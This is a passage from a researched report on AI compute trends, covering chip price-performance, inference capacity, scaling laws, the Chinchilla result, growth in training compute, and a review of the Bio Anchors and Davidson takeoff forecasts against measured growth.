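*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), written for Epoch AI two years earlier, gave a lower figure. The higher figure is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because most of it comes from that single change of generation.

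Price-performance also depends on who buys the chip. Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes a large profit for Nvidia. A company that designs its own chips can avoid that margin, and other buyers could benefit if competition forced Nvidia to lower it. Price-performance would then see a one-time improvement without any advance in technology.

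### Running AI agents

All these figures use peak arithmetic speed, which is a better measure for training a model than for running a finished one. A language model produces text one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's internal numbers from memory, along with stored results from the text so far. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second but read only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes, so it can do almost 600 operations in the time it takes to read one 8-bit number. Serving a single user takes about two operations per number read, which leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

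Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the model's numbers once for all of them. But the stored text is different for each user, and AI agents accumulate a lot of it during long tasks. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, explains that these long contexts fill the chip's fast memory and force operators to move some data to slower memory. The speed of the links between chips then matters as well.

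In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. He applied it to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for running agents had grown much faster than 8-bit computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the combined capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1. The figure comes from an index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once if each has 262,000 tokens of stored text and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this task a GB300 has the capacity of eight H200s, a much bigger advantage than it has in 8-bit arithmetic. Blackwell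 chips supplied 73 per cent of the world's capacity for running AI agents but only half of its peak computing power.

The index models what the hardware could do. In a test with the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the throughput that the index predicted. If older chips fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate is unaffected, but if they came closer to their predicted throughput, true growth was lower. NVIDIA claims an even larger gain for its linked GB300 systems, up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. This is a vendor's best case, and it is further from Epoch AI's estimate than it looks, because a GB300 uses considerably more power than an H200, which makes its gain per megawatt smaller than its gain per chip.

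Epoch AI does not expect agent capacity to keep growing so fast. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. In the model, each chip in Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, has only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. The jump to Blackwell looks unusually large, partly because memory and communication were catching up after years in which arithmetic had improved faster.

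### Limits on energy per operation

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer must use at least *kT* ln 2 of energy to erase one bit of information, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws 700 watts, so at its peak speed it uses about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation, roughly a hundred million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

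Conventional chips can't close most of that gap. One multiplication involves hundreds of transistors or more, and each must switch with far more than the minimum energy to prevent errors from random heat. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors and lose some through leakage.

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the combined effect for CMOS, the kind of transistor circuit used in nearly all present-day chips. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. At that limit, each operation would still use about 70,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a single bit.

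A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings. Efficiency in leading AI supercomputers has recently improved by about 25 per cent a year, and at that rate chips would reach the limit in 24 years, around 2047. At the faster pace that Koomey and colleagues measured between 1946 and 2009, they would reach it in 12. The 200-fold estimate is much less certain than these figures suggest, but a tenfold error in either direction would move the 2047 date by only about ten years. Other designs might pass the limit. In principle, a reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could use less energy than even Landauer's minimum, though nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

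Performance per dollar could continue to rise for a while after energy efficiency stopped improving, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. An H100 running at full power for four years uses about 24,500 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $1,700 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip itself cost about $26,000 in 2025. But even if chips became almost free, buyers would still have to pay for electricity, so at a fixed efficiency the price of computation could not keep falling unless electricity became cheaper.

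## The computing power used to train AI, 2010 to 2026

The compute used in the largest AI training runs has grown much faster than computing performance per dollar, because developers have also spent far more. The evidence comes from estimates of how much computation went into individual models, and some of those estimates are much more reliable than others.

### Estimating the compute in one training run

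Few developers publish the number of FLOP in a training run, so researchers work it out from other details. If they know the size of the model and the amount of training data, they can count the operations. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, over and over. To make a prediction, the program multiplies each of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes two calculations for each layer of the model, one for the layer's own parameters and one that carries the error to the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the cost of each calculation at about that of the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four FLOP per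 parameter. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore used this formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Text that a model trains on twice counts twice. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts. The formula leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with earlier ones, which is small for short texts but grows for longer texts.

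Researchers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the run achieved). OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applies both methods to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that took five to six days to train on two GPUs. Each GPU had a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 33 per cent. Over 5.5 days, this gives a total of 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the two GPUs, close to the 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP found by counting operations.

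The two methods don't always agree so well, because many papers do not report utilisation and a guess at it can easily be wrong by a factor of two. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3's training run achieved about 25 per cent of peak speed, while Google's language model LaMDA achieved 56.5 per cent.

Developers of closed models may disclose neither a model's size nor the chips used to train it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes a third method that doesn't need either. Researchers plot test scores against training compute for models where they know both, fit a curve, and read off the compute that matches the closed model's scores. This assumes that the developer of the closed model was about as efficient as the others. Using these estimates as evidence that more compute leads to better scores would be circular, and Epoch AI advises against it.

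Epoch AI groups its estimates by their likely error. It gives a 90 per cent chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 for its best estimates, 10 for the middle group and 31 for those it calls speculative. GPT-4 is in the last group because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of its chips and training time. Its estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a factor of 31 either way gives a range of about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶. Errors this large can make a comparison between two models worthless, but they matter less for a trend that spans nine orders of magnitude.

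Figures for training compute usually cover only the final training run, not failed attempts or earlier experiments. An operation on a 16-bit number also counts the same as one on a 32-bit number, so part of the growth in FLOP comes from the switch to numbers with fewer bits.

### How loss falls with scale

A language model's loss measures how well it predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a 10 per cent chance would have a loss of 2.3.

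Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power of each input, as long as the other inputs do not hold it back:

- With enough data, loss is proportional to parameters^(−0.076).
- With a large enough model, it is proportional to tokens^(−0.095).
- With the best model size for each budget, it is proportional to compute^(−0.050).

Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by 5 per cent, and using ten times as much compute cuts it by 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.050)). If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase would take between eight and nine years.

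These formulas, called scaling laws, gave developers a reason to expect that a larger budget would produce a better model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models rather than laws of nature, because the exponents differ between experiments. Loss cannot fall to zero, since even a perfect model could not always predict the next word a person will write.

### What Chinchilla changed

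With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers trained several of the largest models, which had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, on only about 300 billion tokens each.

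*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) tested this advice by training more than 400 models. In one experiment, the researchers trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, the loss fell and then rose as the models got larger, because a model that is too large uses up the budget before it has seen enough text. The lowest point of each curve gave the best model size for that budget.

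They also fitted a formula to the results of all the runs, with *N* for parameters and *D* for tokens:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that even an ideal model would have, the second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. With a fixed computing budget, making the model 1 per cent larger means using about 1 per cent less text. At the best split, the effects of these two changes on the loss cancel out, so α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. The best model size therefore grows as the budget to the power β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of the budget.

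Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with computation, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues. An exponent of 0.50 means that a developer with ten times as much computation should make both the model and the training text about 3.2 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower the rate during a run, and the model improves noticeably as it falls. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all runs, so losses measured partway through, while the rate was still high, made short training look worse than it was.

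Researchers often summarise the new result as 20 tokens per parameter. The formula for training compute then gives a budget of 120*N*² for a model with *N* parameters, so the best *N* for a given budget is √(budget/120). By this rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's budget to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

To test their prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla's loss on one standard collection of text was only about 4 per cent lower, so a small gain in prediction can go with a noticeable gain in test scores.

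The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, and because Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two large runs to compare. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the third method, disputes the confidence intervals. The objection is reasonable, since the original interval for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, is implausibly narrow for a fit to some 400 runs. The main finding does not depend on that interval, because the other two methods gave similar exponents.

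Many developers now train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 20-token rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, without counting the compute later used to run the model. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of the compute needed to train on it. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training, running it has taken as much compute as training it. For Chinchilla, that would be 4.2 trillion tokens. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save compute overall by training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends.

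### Why the 3.4-month doubling did not last

In May 2018, OpenAI published *AI and compute*, a study of the compute used to train 15 AI systems. The systems were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. The first was AlexNet, and the largest was AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months.

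OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It noted that cost would eventually limit the trend, but cautioned against assuming that this would happen soon. The trend stopped almost at once. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in October 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the increase would have been about 550-fold.

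Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) re-examined the period in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, using a larger sample of 123 milestone systems from 1952 onwards. Most came from papers that were highly cited, historically important or a clear advance on earlier results. For the period OpenAI had studied, they found a doubling every 3.7 months across 31 systems, almost the same as OpenAI's result, so OpenAI had not simply miscalculated.

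"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" suggests that OpenAI had mixed two groups of models. From late 2015, large companies began a few training runs that used around 100 times as much compute as the others. A line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero starts in one group and ends in the other, so it makes a jump in budgets that companies can't repeat every year look like steady growth. One rough estimate puts the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, while another puts GPT-3, nearly three years later, at $4.6 million.

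The division into two groups is partly a matter of judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that would select them, and they were not confident in the distinction. They also suggested that the data could be read as a single trend that slowed after 2017.

In 2024, with three times as much data, Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest when they came out. It found strong evidence of a slowdown around 2018 and suggested a different cause. In the early 2010s, experiments were small compared with the compute available, so researchers could scale up quickly with modest clusters of GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation either. Both accounts imply that the early growth rate depended on a low starting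 point.

Language models followed the same pattern a few years later. Their training compute grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but growth among the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models in the rest of AI.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21 months |
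| OpenAI, 15 well-known systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 72 regular-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 16 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, ten largest models to date, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, leading language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

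In the first row, compute grew no faster than computing became cheaper. Nordhaus found that price-performance doubled every 18 months on average, so the budget for a typical training run seems to have stayed roughly flat for half a century. The rapid growth since 2010 therefore came from people's willingness to spend more as well as from changes in technology.

The choice of sample matters less in the later rows, except for the 16 large-scale systems. Sevilla and colleagues thought the slow growth in that group might be noise, or might reflect the chip shortage, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets, or companies keeping their largest models secret. But putting just the two AlphaGo systems back into Epoch AI's sample of the ten largest models lowered its estimate of growth after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

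Epoch AI checked its growth rate of four to five times a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. The projection was that the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, would use 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test, because the data behind the growth rate included GPT-4. Data from before GPT-3 would have given a rate of 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on the sample, and so a projection of about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore have predicted GPT-4's training compute to roughly the right order of magnitude.

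Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train AI is currently growing fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. After five years, growth at the higher rate would result in 7.6 times as much computing power as growth at the lower rate.

### Where the fivefold growth comes from

Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplying these rates gives roughly the fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 76 per cent of the product and cheaper computation for 24 per cent.

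The compute trend starts in 2020, while the price-performance figure starts in 2023. If chips improved by only 30 per cent a year, as Rahman estimated in 2024, their share of fivefold growth would fall to 16 per cent.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found slower growth in spending over a longer period. They estimated the amortised cost of a training run, which charges the run only for the part of the chips' working life it uses. For the most compute-intensive models, this cost has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.0 to 3.1. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, rising spending accounts for 61 per cent of that growth, or only about half at the low end of the interval.

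Spending is thus probably the main cause, and its share seems to have increased.

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth since 2018 by what developers did with their money:

| Cause | Growth per year | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on one of the three. Utilisation may have contributed another factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had a figure for it.

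Developers used 2.6 times as many chip-hours each year than the year before, because they used more chips and ran them for longer. The gain from faster chips also came partly from higher spending, since newer chips usually cost more.

### Landmark models

| Model | Date | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| The first transformer, a translation model | June 2017 | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
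| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 2 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 6 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The most influential models have not always used the most compute. The first version of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of AlphaGo Zero, which appeared four months later.

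The record for training compute rose about 1,700-fold between GPT-3 and xAI's Grok 4, in a little over five years, or 4.3-fold a year. This is within Epoch AI's interval but below its central estimate, which is based on a trend among the five largest language models rather than the records alone.

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. A year of growth at the usual rate should have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers may not have attempted one, but it seems more likely that they kept it secret, because the supply of chips has kept growing. Outsiders can't confirm this. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the record from Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 and includes the caveat that estimates for recent and undisclosed models may change. Claims of fivefold growth for 2026 therefore rely mostly on data from earlier years.

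### GPT-5 and the move to reinforcement learning

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern.

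Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to a change in training methods. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training) and then improve it with further training (post-training). In reinforcement learning, one form of post-training, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Until recently, pre-training used about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of reinforcement learning.

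Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of a developer that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch AI bases this tenfold saving on limited data, and the true figure varies from test to test.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments, training tasks and time, at a time when Anthropic's models were ahead of OpenAI's at coding. A large model is also awkward to train and expensive to run. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, recalls that no single cluster had enough compute to train it, so OpenAI had to use several. The price listed on the same page for GPT-4.5 is 15 times that of the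 smaller GPT-4o for input and ten times for output. Epoch AI thinks running costs may have contributed to the choice of a smaller model for GPT-5, but isn't sure how much.

The saving from switching to post-training cannot last long. By one estimate, developers were increasing this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of pre-training, it would equal pre-training after eight months, and every further increase would then add substantially to the total computing power used. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that in early 2025 laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic expected to sustain their rate of growth in reinforcement learning for no more than one or two years.

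Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but the prediction is hard to check without a disclosed figure for the model's training compute.

Other leading models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much by the end of that period. The growth rate describes the largest models, which are not always the most capable. A forecaster who assumes that the most capable model follows the compute trend could be wrong about its training compute by more than a factor of ten.

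Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to define. The model has to write out many attempts at each task, so much of the compute goes into running the model rather than adjusting it. The formula of six FLOP per parameter per token does not cover discarded attempts. AlphaGo Zero posed a similar problem, since most of its compute went into simulated games. Developers can also have a large model write training text for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one.

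The final training run is only part of what a developer spends on computing. Epoch AI concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and less to final training runs or to serving users. In 2018, OpenAI had believed that most neural-network computation worldwide went to running models for users. From similar reports, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing, including final runs, in 2024. It projects $9 billion for 2025, even though OpenAI's new flagship model that year used less training compute than its predecessor.

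## Dating advanced AI from compute, 2020 to 2026: the biological anchors model

Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when $1,000 would buy a machine as fast as a brain. By 2020 developers were paying millions of dollars to train a single model, so Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model and when a developer could afford it. She called a model transformative if many copies of it would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method became known as biological anchors, or Bio Anchors, because she based most of her estimates of the required compute on biology.

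Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, describing her numbers as "very much in flux". The report put the median date for advanced AI near 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls Cotra's report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and attributes its late date mainly to one badly estimated number.

### Six estimates of the compute required

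Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough. The amount depends on what counts as the brain's training, which might be a single childhood or the whole of evolution. She weighted six possibilities, called anchors, and assumed the algorithms of 2020 for all of them. The table follows Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
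|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a network as fast as a brain, with up to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and years per lesson | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
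| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 per cent. Cotra kept the other 10 for the possibility that all six figures were far too low.

Cotra's inputs for the lifetime anchor pointed to about 10²⁷ FLOP. Spread over 32 years, or about a billion seconds, that is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousand times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Most of the difference probably comes from her allowance for the inefficiency of machine learning, which she put at about 2.5 orders of magnitude. She still thought 10²⁷ was too low, partly because it implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game StarCraft, would already produce transformative AI.

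For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. If neurons are a billion years old, a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP works out at roughly 3,000 FLOP/s per worm. (Alexander gives 10⁴⁵ for this anchor.)

The neural-network estimates, which carry most of the weight, have the form

training compute ≈ *F* × *H* × *D*.

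*F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. For a language model, one subjective second covers three or four words. *D* is the number of data points, which Cotra estimated from the number of parameters using scaling laws. *H* is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The horizon is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but a model that learned to manage a company from its annual results would need a year of experience per data point. Cotra considered *H* her largest source of uncertainty, and it ranges over nine orders of magnitude.

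When the anchors are ordered by the compute they require, their cumulative weight reaches 50% within the medium-horizon anchor. The median requirement is therefore around 10³⁵ FLOP, between 11 and 12 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training used.

### When a developer could afford it

Cotra expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025. After that she assumed three slower trends:

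- Compute per dollar would double about every 2.5 years, until it had improved a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest run would double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the richest country. She based the cap on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
- Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that varied with the anchor.

These correspond to annual factors of 1.32, 1.41 and 1.26 to 1.41. Multiplied together, they make effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grow about 2.5-fold, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, a year. At that rate, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, from 2020 to 2050.

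The full model calculates, for each year, the probability that a developer could afford the required computation. It gives 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that these results had been close to her own view at the time. She also thought the model gave too much probability to early dates, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and too little to late ones, because researchers would have time to find other routes.

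### Davidson's model of AI that speeds up research

Cotra fixed her growth rates in advance. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, let AI change them. His 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, keeps her comparison between a compute requirement and what developers can afford, and adds a feedback loop:

1. Models trained with more effective compute can automate a larger share of tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. A task counts only if automating it would be profitable and firms could make the necessary changes within a year.
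2. When AI can do about a fifth of these tasks, investors "wake up" to its value and spending rises much faster.
3. AI also does a growing part of the research on chips and algorithms. This raises effective compute, which allows still more automation.

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson's central estimate is that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to perform all cognitive tasks as to perform 20 per cent of them, and his model's median time between the two is three years. He based the compute estimate partly on how animal behaviour changes with brain size. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* says he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation.

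The speed of the last stage depends heavily on the returns to software research. The model assumes that doubling the research input produces 1.25 doublings in software efficiency. In a simplified version, let *R* be all the research done so far, so that software efficiency is proportional to *R*^1.25. Once AI does all the research, better software allows the same chips to run more AI researchers, and research speeds up in proportion:

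d*R*/d*t* = *cR*^1.25

Each doubling of *R* then takes 16 per cent less time than the one before. If the exponent were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last. Kurzweil's similar equation had an exponent of exactly 1.

According to Alexander, the feedback loop moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. At its default settings, Davidson's interactive model gave a date of about 2040 for AI that could do every task people were paid to do in 2020. In February 2026, Alexander thought self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect, so it cannot explain why AI had already advanced faster than Cotra expected.

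### The expected and measured growth rates

Alexander took his explanation from a 2025 report card on Davidson's model, in which John Crox used Epoch AI's data. The compute used in training had grown 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic progress had made it 3.0 times as effective each year. Together, these made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year (the two factors are rounded). On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares this with the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra and Davidson supposedly expected.

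The second 3.6 is probably a mistake, because it is the measured growth of raw compute, and Cotra's assumptions multiply to only about 2.5. *Takeoff Speeds Update*, a post that fits Alexander's description of the report card, also gives 2.5 as the original rate in Davidson's model, and gives about 12 as the measured rate.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting from 2020 |
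|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6× | Expected rate according to Astral Codex Ten | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7× | Measured rate according to Astral Codex Ten | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 12× | Measured rate in *Takeoff Speeds Update* | 11.1 | 2031 |

Only the lowest rate reproduces Cotra's median. The forecast was therefore further off than Alexander's comparison suggests, by 18 years instead of ten.

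Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of compute but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, at 30 per cent a year instead of 200. Algorithmic progress was indeed the largest error, but it accounts for only about 56 per cent of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from raw compute, which grew 3.6-fold a year when Cotra's long-run assumptions implied less than twofold. Part of that was the lengthening of training runs, which both models ignored. Correcting only the algorithms would have moved the date to 2036, and correcting only the compute would have moved it to 2038. (This is a little unfair to Cotra, since she did expect faster spending growth before 2025.)

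Davidson's model also had growth in raw compute slowing sharply. It let developers use at most 10 per cent of the world's computing for training, and according to a note in *Takeoff Speeds Update*, growth would then fall to about 25 per cent a year after 2029.

According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers. In *Takeoff Speeds Update*, however, the new growth rates move full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 comes from lowering the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. The post assumes that the best AI systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could already automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. On Davidson's curve, systems at that level need a little over five orders of magnitude more effective compute for full automation.

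The lower requirement alone would give 2032, and both changes together would give late 2028. The post then considers slower growth and several scenarios, with dates from 2026 to 2035 and a mean of 2030.

The figure of 2.5 per cent is an educated guess, based on interviews with AI researchers and on tests by METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own. In those tests, two models matched what human experts achieved in about four hours of research engineering. According to the post, the share is hard to pin down, and a value of 0.25 per cent or 15 per cent would change the forecast substantially. About half of the shift to 2030 therefore depends on a judgement about what AI could do in 2024, and the other half on measured growth.

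### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers choose a level of performance and compare the training compute needed to reach it in different years. If it took 100 units in 2020 and 25 in 2022, algorithms improved fourfold in two years, or twofold a year.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained leading image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019, and stopped each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The most efficient model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across six models, the compute required halved about every 16 months, which means algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year.

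Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on improving an image-recognition score but could not yet test ideas on a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that little work had gone into this part of the report, and expected many readers to change the number.

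On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment again explains about 30 per cent of the difference between her rate and the measured threefold rate, and the rest comes from her source. If she had kept the 16-month halving time, her model would have reached twelve orders of magnitude in about 2044, which is still far too late by today's estimates.

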